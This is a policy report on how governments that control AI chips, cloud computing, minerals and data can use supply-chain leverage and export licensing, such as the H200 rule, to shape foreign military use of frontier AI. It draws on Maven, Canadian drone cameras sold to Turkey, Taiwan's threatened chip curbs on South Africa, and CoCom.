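# How States That Control Chips, Cloud Computing, Data and Standards Can Set Terms for Military Use of Frontier AI

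## The parts of a military AI system and the states that supply them

Armed forces have long used computers to sort intelligence. Since about 2024, some have also used frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. These models read reports, answer questions in ordinary language, write software and propose plans. Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them and run them in large data centres full of specialised chips. The supply chain for these chips begins with minerals, many of them from China, and runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A government with legal power over one stage of that chain can withhold the product from a foreign army or supply it on conditions. It is unclear how far such conditions can control the way an army uses AI.

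In this report, a critical input is something that a military AI system requires and that cannot be replaced quickly. The supplier state is the government with legal power over the export or supply of that input, whether or not it owns the firm that makes it. The recipient is the state, armed force or company that obtains the input. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can block or restrict the rest of the chain.

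### One targeting system

The best documented wartime use of a frontier model is in the Maven Smart System, the American military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, gives the fullest public account of the system. Maven merges drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and shows the analyst a map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision programs search the video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. The analyst checks the label, selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the strike from the same screen.

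CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. That is about ten times as many as they could hit before they had Maven. The system's user base grew from roughly 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 in September 2026. The later figure comes from a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

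The frontier model was added later. It lets analysts ask questions in plain English, finds patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections, and suggests courses of action. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. How much the model adds is uncertain. CSIS repeats an anonymous intelligence official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a force that lost its frontier model would still work far faster than it did before Maven.

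The US military also uses AI for work other than targeting. Maven's language models help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, which is a slow legal task. During the Iran war, technical staff built dozens of AI prototypes alongside military transport planners (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). A general-purpose Pentagon portal now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

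Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, places commercial language models adapted for intelligence analysis, command and targeting nearer the civilian end of a spectrum, and software that guides a drone or missile to its target at the military end. The language models need far more computing power. A drone's program does one narrow job, such as keeping a camera locked on a vehicle after the radio link fails. It fits on a small onboard processor, and an army can copy it onto thousands of drones at little cost. A frontier model needs racks of advanced chips to answer questions, and far more of them during training. A government that controls advanced chips and data centres therefore has leverage over the model that helps an analyst choose targets, but very little over the program that guides a drone over the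 last kilometre to its target.

### From the screen down to the mine

Palantir, an American data company, supplies the application, the screen with the map. The ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. Several NATO allies also use the application.

The model is the next layer down. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, and CSIS reported that Claude had supplied all of Maven's language capability. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described the department as "single-threaded on one vendor" and said that connecting a replacement to classified systems took a lot of work. The department looked for replacements after Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced agreements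 with seven American companies to deploy frontier AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was preparing to complete that move by October.

AI models run in data centres, and customers can rent computing in them over the internet through the commercial cloud. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures for the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon had 26% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and China's Alibaba 4% each. These figures cover all cloud services, most of which are unrelated to AI or armies, but not classified data centres, which operate apart from the public internet.

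Chip ownership is a better guide to AI in particular. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it understates what they can use, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to filling the gap. Some companies that build leading models rent computing from chip owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

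American firms also design most of these chips. Nvidia chips provide most of the AI computing power at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, while Google relies largely on its own design. In China, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's comparison of rated speeds, though real performance may differ.

An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. The type it uses, high-bandwidth memory, consists of memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. Three firms share this market. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33%, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). No Chinese firm is on that list, but China's CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the market for ordinary memory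 in a year.

Nvidia owns no chip factory. Like most chip designers, it pays a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture its designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the foundry market, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These shares include older, simpler chips for cars and household goods, so they only roughly show who can make AI processors. TSMC's more advanced production lines, which AI processors need, were fully booked.

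The foundry in turn depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. This is the clearest chokepoint in the chain. Immersion machines, the next most advanced type, use longer-wavelength light and a film of liquid. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing each layer several times. ASML has an estimated 98.7% of that market too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China has begun to build its own immersion machines, about five in 2026 compared with ASML's usual 130 or so a year, but many of their critical parts still come from Japan. A Chinese EUV prototype produces the right light but had not printed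 a chip when the Tom's Hardware article was written. The official goal is working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

The positions reverse at the bottom of the supply chain, in raw minerals. China was the world's largest producer of 39 mineral commodities in 2023, according to the US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). Gallium is the most lopsided case. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) reports that China accounts for 99% of primary production, that the United States has produced none since 1987, and that many defence electronics use gallium compounds for which no effective substitute exists. AI processors are made of silicon, so gallium matters more for the lasers, sensors and communications equipment around them, which a targeting system needs just as much.

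A 99% share does not give China complete control, though. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and lifted the ban only in November 2025. Schnebele estimates that American gallium imports still more than doubled in 2025, at a price about 30% higher. The quantities are tiny (25 tonnes, worth some $15 million), and in earlier years the United States had bought more gallium from Canada and Japan than from China.

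The last input is data, for which there is no useful market-share figure. Maven's data comes mostly from the military's own drones, satellites and listening posts, with some commercial imagery. An army without a large satellite fleet has to buy or borrow imagery of the battlefield, so the policies of the supplier's government matter a good deal.

Sorted by government instead of by part, the chain looks like this:

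| Government | What firms under its law supply | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% of cloud services (four firms); 71% of AI computing power (five firms); most AI chip designs; 18% of high-bandwidth memory | Haranas; Epoch AI; Counterpoint Research |
| Taiwan | 76% of contract chipmaking (TSMC and UMC) | TrendForce |
| South Korea | 83% of high-bandwidth memory; 6% of contract chipmaking | Counterpoint Research; TrendForce |
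| Netherlands | All EUV machines; about 99% of immersion machines | TechInsights; Tom's Hardware |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment (Tokyo Electron is among the top five makers); parts for China's own lithography machines | TechInsights; Tom's Hardware |
| China | 99% of primary gallium; 5% of contract chipmaking (SMIC alone); 4% of cloud services (Alibaba alone) | Schnebele; TrendForce; Haranas |

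No government controls the whole supply chain. The United States is strongest at the top, in models and data centres, and China is strongest at the bottom. American allies and partners supply the stages in between that are hardest to replace.

### Governments, companies and three relationships

A company and its government have different powers over the same product. Nvidia can set the price of a chip, choose its customers and decide whose orders to fill first. The US government can forbid a sale that Nvidia wants to make. Sometimes the company acts alone. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite service there. Ukraine, as Gupta points out, had no standing to compel him. In other cases the government acts through the company. During the Iran war the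 satellite firm Planet Labs withheld its images of the region indefinitely at the White House's request. The effect on a general who needs the connection or the images is much the same, but SpaceX could have solved the first problem by changing its mind, while the second was for the US government to settle.

A supplier state wants to use this power as leverage, which is the ability to change a recipient's conduct by threatening to withhold an input or promising to supply it. It usually states its demands as conditions of access, which are requirements the recipient must meet to get or keep the input. One clause of China's 2024 notice on exports to the United States bars sales of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users, which is an end-user condition, and for military purposes, which is an end-use condition. A separate clause bans sales of gallium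 and some other materials to American buyers in general. China has suspended the general ban until 27 January 2027 but kept the military one, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

That notice is part of a rivalry in which the supplier would mostly prefer the other side's military to be weaker. The United States restricts chip exports to China, and China restricts mineral exports to the United States.

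Relations between a supplier and a client are friendlier, but the dependence is often deeper. The client buys with the supplier's approval and then needs its help for years. Gupta's main case is India, where 90% of AI computing runs on American servers and all of the more than 38,000 AI chips in the national programme are foreign. Older weapons create similar dependence. France sold India Rafale fighter jets but kept the source code, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, draws a parallel with the F-35, an American jet whose foreign owners worry that Washington could ground it by withholding software updates.

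Ariga is mainly interested in a third relationship, in which the United States depends on its allies. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply things the American military cannot do without, and several of them are members of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains. Ariga argues that by setting conditions on access, agreeing standards and requiring assurance (evidence, such as tests or audits, that a system meets a stated requirement), such countries can "help shape the operational guardrails of frontier systems". An operational guardrail is a rule or technical limit on how a military uses an AI system in operations, such as a requirement that a person approve each strike. However, these countries are small suppliers to a very large customer that also guarantees their security.

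### Whether, how much and how

A supplier can affect whether a military has AI, how much it has, and how it uses AI. These are separate effects, which makes Ariga's claim more ambitious than it may look.

If a supplier state withholds half the new chips ordered by an army with a system like Maven, the army still has a targeting model, but fewer analysts can use it at once, or they have to use a smaller, weaker one. If the state also cuts off the chips already in service, for example by ending the cloud contract that provides them, the army might have no frontier model and would have to rely on computer vision and people reading reports. Either outcome could matter a great deal in a war, but neither requires anyone to check a target more carefully before a strike. Officers short of computing power might even check less if they had used the model to help with checking.

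A rule that a person must approve each strike does not change how many chips an army has. A supplier can bring about such a rule from outside only if it asks for the rule, the recipient would rather accept it than go without the input, and someone can find out whether officers follow it in combat. A shortage of chips in a rival's data centres is therefore good evidence that export controls reduce how much AI the rival has, but it is no evidence about the rival's rules for using the AI it still has.

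## When control of an input gives a government leverage

A supplier state that wants a foreign army to adopt a rule, such as human approval of each strike, has leverage only if it can make the army prefer accepting the rule to going without the input.

The leverage a government gains from controlling an input depends on what buyers could do if it cut off their supply, so a large market share does not guarantee leverage. American gallium imports, for example, rose despite China's export ban.

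Leverage also differs from denial and persuasion. A government that wants only denial withholds an input to weaken the recipient and asks for nothing in return. Persuasion can change an army's rules without a threat, as when an ally's officers convince it that human approval prevents mistakes. The test for telling persuasion from leverage is whether the army would have adopted the rule even if its supply had not depended on doing so. Outsiders will struggle to apply this test, because few governments admit to having given in.

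### Dependence that runs mostly one way

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written with Nazi Germany's trade in south-eastern Europe in mind. Germany bought a large share of the exports of Bulgaria and its neighbours, while each of them made up a small share of Germany's trade. Either side could stop trading, but the smaller country would suffer far more. Hirschman called the power this gave Germany the influence effect of trade. It grows with how much the weaker partner gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it.

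He separated this from the supply effect, by which imports make a country militarily stronger. The two effects conflict when the goods are chips for an army. A supplier has to sell chips before it can threaten to stop, and the chips it sells in the meantime make the army better at finding targets.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks in their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence". Many networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries payment messages between banks. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure. A government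 with legal authority over a cloud data centre can do both, but once a chip has left for a foreign army's own building, the government can do little of either until the army wants to buy another.

### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose an army rents the computing for its targeting model from a foreign supplier, which threatens to cut off service unless the army meets a demand. Let *L* be the army's total loss if the computing stops, and *C* its loss from meeting the demand. If the army believed both the threat and the supplier's promise to continue service in return for compliance, it would comply whenever *C* was smaller than *L*.

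In practice the army has doubts. Let *p* be the chance, in its eyes, that the supplier cuts it off if it refuses, and *q* the chance that the supplier keeps supplying it if it complies. Refusing costs *p* × *L* on average. Complying costs *C*, plus (1 − *q*) × *L* for the risk of losing the computing anyway. So the army complies only if

*C* < (*p* + *q* − 1) × *L*

The right-hand side is the most the supplier can extract. Under pure denial, the army loses the computing whatever it does, so *p* is 1, *q* is 0 and the right-hand side is zero. Pure denial therefore gives the supplier no leverage, however badly the army needs the chips.

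In an invented example, an army values the computing at $100 million a year and plans ten years ahead, so *L* is $1,000 million. The supplier wants the army to close a joint weapons programme with a third country, at a one-off cost of $400 million. The army puts *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.8, so the most it would pay is 0.7 × $1,000 million, or $700 million. Closing the programme costs less than that, so the army complies.

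Now suppose the army could have an equally good substitute after three years by spending $50 million on development. Its loss falls to $350 million, made up of three years of lost computing plus the $50 million. It would then refuse even if it were certain the supplier would keep its word. The table shows this and some other changes, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Loss without the input | Most the army would pay | Demand costing 400 |
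|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 1,000 | 700 | Complies |
| Equal substitute after three years | 350 | 245 | Refuses |
| Substitute after three years, worth 20 a year less | 490 | 343 | Refuses |
| No substitute, but the supplier gives up after five years | 500 | 350 | Refuses |
| No substitute, but the army doubts the promise (*q* = 0.4) | 1,000 | 300 | Refuses |

The fourth row covers the supplier's own costs. A supplier that withholds an input loses sales and may face retaliation. If this costs it $30 million a year and it will bear no more than $150 million in total, it can hold out for five years. An army that knows this only has to wait until then.

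Most rules on the use of AI cost something every year instead of all at once, which changes the answer. Suppose human approval of each strike costs the army $40 million a year, again $400 million over ten years. An army that expects a substitute in three years can follow the rule until then for $120 million, well below the $210 million (0.7 × $300 million) it would pay for three years of computing. It can drop the rule once it no longer depends on the supplier.

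The real quantities are much harder to measure. *C* includes the embarrassment of giving in, so *C* is higher when the supplier makes the same demand in public.

### Canadian cameras on Turkish drones

The Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone made by the Turkish firm Baykar, originally depended on a Canadian camera, L3Harris Wescam's CMX-15D, to observe the ground and mark targets with a laser. *Canada again shipping UAV sensors to Türkiye*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, puts Canada's exports of such sensors to Turkey at up to $301 million between 2017 and early 2020.

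Canada stopped issuing new export permits to Turkey in October 2019, after Turkish troops entered north-eastern Syria, and began to allow exceptions in April 2020. Between those dates, a senior Turkish procurement official promised in writing that the cameras would not go to any third party. In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan used TB2 drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. The foreign ministry's review of the affair, Global Affairs Canada's *Final report*, describes a photograph of drone wreckage showing a serial number. Wescam said it had delivered a unit with that number in September 2020, under a permit that named the Turkish navy as the user.

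Canada suspended the relevant export permits from 5 October 2020 and cancelled them in April 2021. Radio Canada International's *Canada cancels 29 high-tech arms exports permits to Turkey* (2021) gives the total as 29. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement from Minister Garneau to announce the cancellation of export permits* (2021), the foreign minister declared the use inconsistent with Turkey's assurances. His officials, however, had been unsure whether Turkey's promise about cameras covered a Turkish drone with a camera built into it.

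Turkey turned to CATS, a camera from the state-backed firm Aselsan. Baykar test-fired a missile with it in November 2020, a month after the suspension. Turkey had already sped up its own work before the official embargo because it had trouble buying the Canadian camera, according to *Embargoes don't disrupt but help Turkey nationalize defense products* (2021) in Daily Sabah, a pro-government Turkish newspaper. Making the cameras in quantity took longer. Aselsan had delivered 40 by May 2022 and was building six a month, its chief told Daily Sabah (*Aselsan to ramp up drone electro-optics output, unveil upgraded versions*, 2022). CATS was also about 20 kilograms heavier than the Canadian model. Military Africa, a trade publication, reports that Poland, Pakistan, Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan chose a South African sensor for their TB2s instead.

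Canada reopened the trade in January 2024, days after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO, which needed every member's consent. Daily Sabah's *Canada resumes weapons exports to Türkiye, including drone tech* (2024) cites a person familiar with the deal who said the two governments had agreed on that order. So Turkey had leverage of its own from an unrelated matter. Still, Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters No. 1108* (2024) requires exporters supplying the Turkish state to obtain a Turkish government statement on whether the goods will go on to a country outside NATO other than Ukraine, "in its original form, or incorporated into a weapons system". This addresses the ambiguity about built-in cameras, but it only obliges Turkey to disclose a transfer in advance and does not forbid one.

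Turkey went back to buying Canadian sensors even though Aselsan made its own camera. Project Ploughshares found that Canada shipped sensors worth up to $123 million to Turkey between June 2024 and March 2025. Turkish officials say that embargoes only help their industry, and Aselsan even offered to sell its camera to Canada, but Turkey is unlikely to have bought Canadian sensors on that scale if it had a fully equal substitute. Its position was closer to the third row of the table. Turkey could refuse Canada's terms because its own camera was good enough to use, but it still wanted the Canadian product.

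Canada's threat also came too late to affect the war, because cancelling a permit blocks further exports but does not disable cameras already flying. Canada had approved the permit for the camera in the photograph in September 2019, a month before its suspension, which left existing permits valid. Project Ploughshares argues that the transfer to Azerbaijan would almost certainly have been impossible if Canada had kept the suspension, but this is doubtful for that camera at least.

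### Taiwan's threat to South Africa

Taiwan has about three-quarters of the world's contract chipmaking, and in September 2025 it tried to use this position against South Africa. The two have no formal ties, but South Africa hosts a Taiwanese office in Pretoria that serves as an embassy. South Africa had been pressing Taiwan since 2023 to move the office to Johannesburg, and in July 2025 it downgraded and renamed Taiwan's two offices in the country. *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute* (Tseng and Thompson, 2025) reported that on 23 September Taiwan's economic ministry announced that 47 products, including memory and other chips, would need its approval before shipment to South Africa. According to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025), Taiwan had never before used chips in this way against a country close to China.

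Two days later the ministry suspended the measure. Taiwan's foreign ministry explained that South Africa had asked for negotiations. The controls never took effect, because the announcement had set a 60-day notice period.

BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) reports that Taiwan had exported only about $4 million worth of the restricted goods to South Africa in the previous year. Most Taiwanese-made chips presumably reach South Africa inside phones, cars and computers assembled elsewhere, which the rule would not have covered. South Africa would therefore have lost very little, and China promptly offered to sell it more chips. South Africa could also point to its exports of palladium and related metals, which chipmakers need. Bloomberg's reporters suspected that officials in Taipei had second thoughts about the effect on companies such as TSMC, whose customers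 in other countries might start to worry about their own supply.

Taiwan gave up almost nothing by making the threat and got talks, but South Africa did not drop its demand. South African members of parliament backed the move again in October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *SA MPs Back Taiwan Office Move on 14 October* (2026). The office was still in Pretoria the following month, but chips may have had little to do with that. *南非要求“台灣代表處”遷址三年未果，雙方陷僵局* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, cites South Africa's foreign minister, who called the relocation non-negotiable and said it had been delayed because Taiwan owns the building and South Africa's constitution protects property.

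### CoCom and the problem of several suppliers

Canada and Taiwan each acted alone. The inputs to military AI come from several allied states, which would have to withhold them together. The longest-running example of this is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its record shows how well allied suppliers hold together, but not whether Soviet leaders would have changed their conduct in return for computers, because its purpose was to deny them technology. If some members of a coalition let the technology through, the recipient loses less, just as it would if it had a substitute.

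*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study in the Texas National Security Review, draws three lessons from CoCom. One is that the list of controlled goods grows, because civilian technology adds to military strength, foreign crises create demands for punishment, and politicians accuse officials of being soft. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives the allies' companies more reason to cheat.

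The controls also let a lot of technology through. A CIA deputy director estimated in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Some companies sold it willingly. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied milling machines that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had previously turned the Soviet buyers down, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

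Controls can also divide the allies who impose them. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, a close ally of President Reagan, said "we have been deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told the companies to ignore the order and honour their contracts.

The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival throughout the CoCom embargo, but the economist Philip Hanson, whose work Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, thought the embargo probably delayed Soviet military development. Lind and Mastanduno accept that nobody can cleanly separate the embargo's effect from that of the Soviet economy's own inability to spread new technology, which they think mattered more. They expect controls on China to work less well, because Chinese firms absorb and replace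 foreign technology far more easily than Soviet firms did.

According to the study, some of President Carter's advisers wanted to tighten or loosen export controls in response to Soviet behaviour, and State Department officials at times favoured relaxing them in return for arms-control agreements. Companies complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made contracts impossible to plan. The allies had joined CoCom to keep weapons technology from an enemy, and they refused to let Washington use it as a bargaining tool.

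The same confusion returned in 2025. In April the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. By August it had allowed them again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. Lind and Mastanduno rightly object that such trades undermine the aim of weakening China's military. A government has to choose between selling a chip to a rival as a reward and keeping it out of the rival's hands.

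### Deny, sell widely or bargain

American policymakers have argued about this choice for years. Sam Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, executives and analysts for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, and sorted their views into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage.

Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips, the largest data centres and the weights of frontier models (the numbers that store what a model has learned) within a small group of close allies. Many expect AI to advance enormously within a few years, which could make even a short lead decisive. They worry that the government of a host country such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates could steal model weights from a data centre on its soil, or seize the building. They also argue that having more countries at the frontier would increase the pressure to skip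 safety testing. Opponents reply that China would supply the excluded countries, and that those countries would have little reason to keep cooperating on AI safety.

Diffusion means selling quickly and widely, before Chinese firms can. Customers who build their services on American technology then find it expensive to switch. Supporters often compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change economies and armies, and argue that a brief lead in the best chips would therefore matter little. They also cite Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution, which they say mainly limited the market for British machine makers. Many supporters are companies with chips or software to sell, which is a reason for caution but does not make them wrong. In Hirschman's terms, diffusion builds up dependence that a government could later exploit. But a government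 that has promised never to interrupt sales cannot use that dependence without breaking its promise.

The third group would trade access for concessions, one country at a time. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI want to limit the demands to AI: protection for model weights, reports of AI accidents, and checks on who uses large data centres. Others would ask for military bases, votes at the United Nations or a break with Huawei. The narrower demands have an advantage in the arithmetic above, because the recipient would probably give up less to meet them.

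This strategy depends on rewarding those who comply, and the record of doing so is poor. G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates, reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment so that it could work with Microsoft. Microsoft then complained repeatedly about delays in getting export licences for the project. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials cited the delays as proof of American arrogance and unreliability. Each such episode lowers *q* for the next government that Washington approaches.

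Officials may also lack the time to negotiate better terms. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted chip exports to most of the world. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), replacing the rule with separate deals would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the government had the staff to handle. The likely results were lopsided bargains or an accidental halt to exports.

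Some critics doubt that controlling chips gives a government much leverage. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) uses semiconductors as an example of how hard it is to turn a supply chain into a weapon. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient software have already made chip controls less effective. It recommends combining several controls, including limits on who can use frontier models through the cloud. However, most of its evidence concerns China and shows that controls fail to stop a determined rival. A friendly government that wants thousands of chips for a public data centre, with warranties and engineers, can hardly buy them from smugglers. The article also argues that American policy has changed so often that allies cannot plan around it.

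*Technological Chokepoints*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), argues that a country should work with its allies to protect the chokepoints it controls, and keep them as a deterrent that it seldom uses. There is good evidence for such restraint. Turkey sped up work on its own camera when the Canadian one became hard to buy. Foreign satellite makers designed their products without American parts to avoid US export rules, and the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno. But a deterrent works only if others believe that the supplier would use it, and Taiwan's two days of chip controls probably made that harder to believe.

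## Conditions attached to the sale of chips

A government that allows chip sales abroad usually does so through an export licence, a permit for one company to send particular goods to a particular buyer. The licence can restrict who may have the chips and how they may use them (the end-user and end-use conditions defined earlier). It can specify where the chips go, down to a single building, and how many the buyer gets. It can forbid resale, which was the purpose of Turkey's written promise about Canadian cameras. It can also require the exporter to report on its customers or have the goods tested, so that the government learns whether the other conditions are being met.

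Most of these conditions concern where the chip is. Only an end-use condition covers what people do with it, and export law uses such conditions mainly to separate military from civilian purposes. In principle, a government could write a much more specific condition, such as "only for targeting systems in which an officer approves each strike", but it would then have to accept an army as the buyer.

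### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods. CSIS's early 2025 study *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* sets out BIS's powers. To see how these powers fit together, suppose a company in Shenzhen orders a thousand H200s, powerful Nvidia processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

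BIS keeps a list of goods that need an export licence. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The list covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so it needs a licence to go to China.

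The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control these Nvidia chips even if they go from Taiwan to Shenzhen without entering the United States. The rule covers certain foreign-made goods if American technology or software was used directly to make them, or if the equipment that made them was a product of American technology. TSMC's factories depend on such equipment. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip, and it counted chips made with American machines as American. CSIS observes that practically every chip in the world is American by that definition. The same update restricted high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea, even when a Korean firm ships it from there.

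BIS also restricts sales according to who the buyer is. Its Entity List names companies and institutions, including Huawei, that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. Other rules restrict sales to military end users in China and a few other countries, whether or not BIS has named them. US regulations define a "military end user" as the armed services, the national police, intelligence bodies, and anyone whose work is intended to support a military end use, which covers building an item into a weapon or supporting a weapon's operation, maintenance, development or production. These rules would therefore cover a Shenzhen firm that maintains missile software but not one that just sells shoes online. BIS restricts services too, so American engineers need a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips even if they bring no American goods.

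The outcome usually depends on the last step. BIS publishes a review policy for each type of application. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses nearly all applications, so the licence requirement works as a ban. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application on its merits. Until January 2026, the Shenzhen order would have fallen under a presumption of denial.

BIS had applied that policy to the whole of China in its October 2022 controls because a narrower one had failed. For years the United States had blocked sales of its best chips only to customers with open ties to the Chinese military. CSIS judges that this did little to stop the military from buying through shell companies.

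### The H200 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), has been in force since 15 January and moves chips in the H200's class to case-by-case review if the exporter supplies nine certifications. Officials can still refuse an application that includes all nine.

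**Performance ceilings.** A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 easily qualifies. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so it remains subject to the presumption of denial.

The ceilings keep the best chips out of licensed trade, but a buyer can compensate by using more of the weaker ones. About 2.3 H200s have the same rated processing power as one B200, though they need more space, electricity and networking. Earlier ceilings, in force after October 2022, still let Nvidia sell China slightly slower chips that, by BIS's own estimate, trained AI models nearly as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on one of these types, the H800, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023.

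The **50% cap** limits the total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau to half the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States. The count runs from the model's US launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. (In the rule's introduction, the cap is based on the number of products instead of TPP, but the two methods give the same result when the chips are identical.) A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, cannot qualify because it has no US shipments.

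The cap applies to each chip model separately and stops China from receiving more of that model than the United States does. It does not limit how many chips a single buyer can get. It would do little to restrict military use, since a national allowance of 500,000 chips is many times larger than the few thousand an army might need.

**American supply.** The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity those customers need. This condition protects American AI companies from shortages but does not restrict what Chinese buyers do with the chips.

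**Bans on military use.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the sale. Military users and listed companies may not use the chips remotely either.

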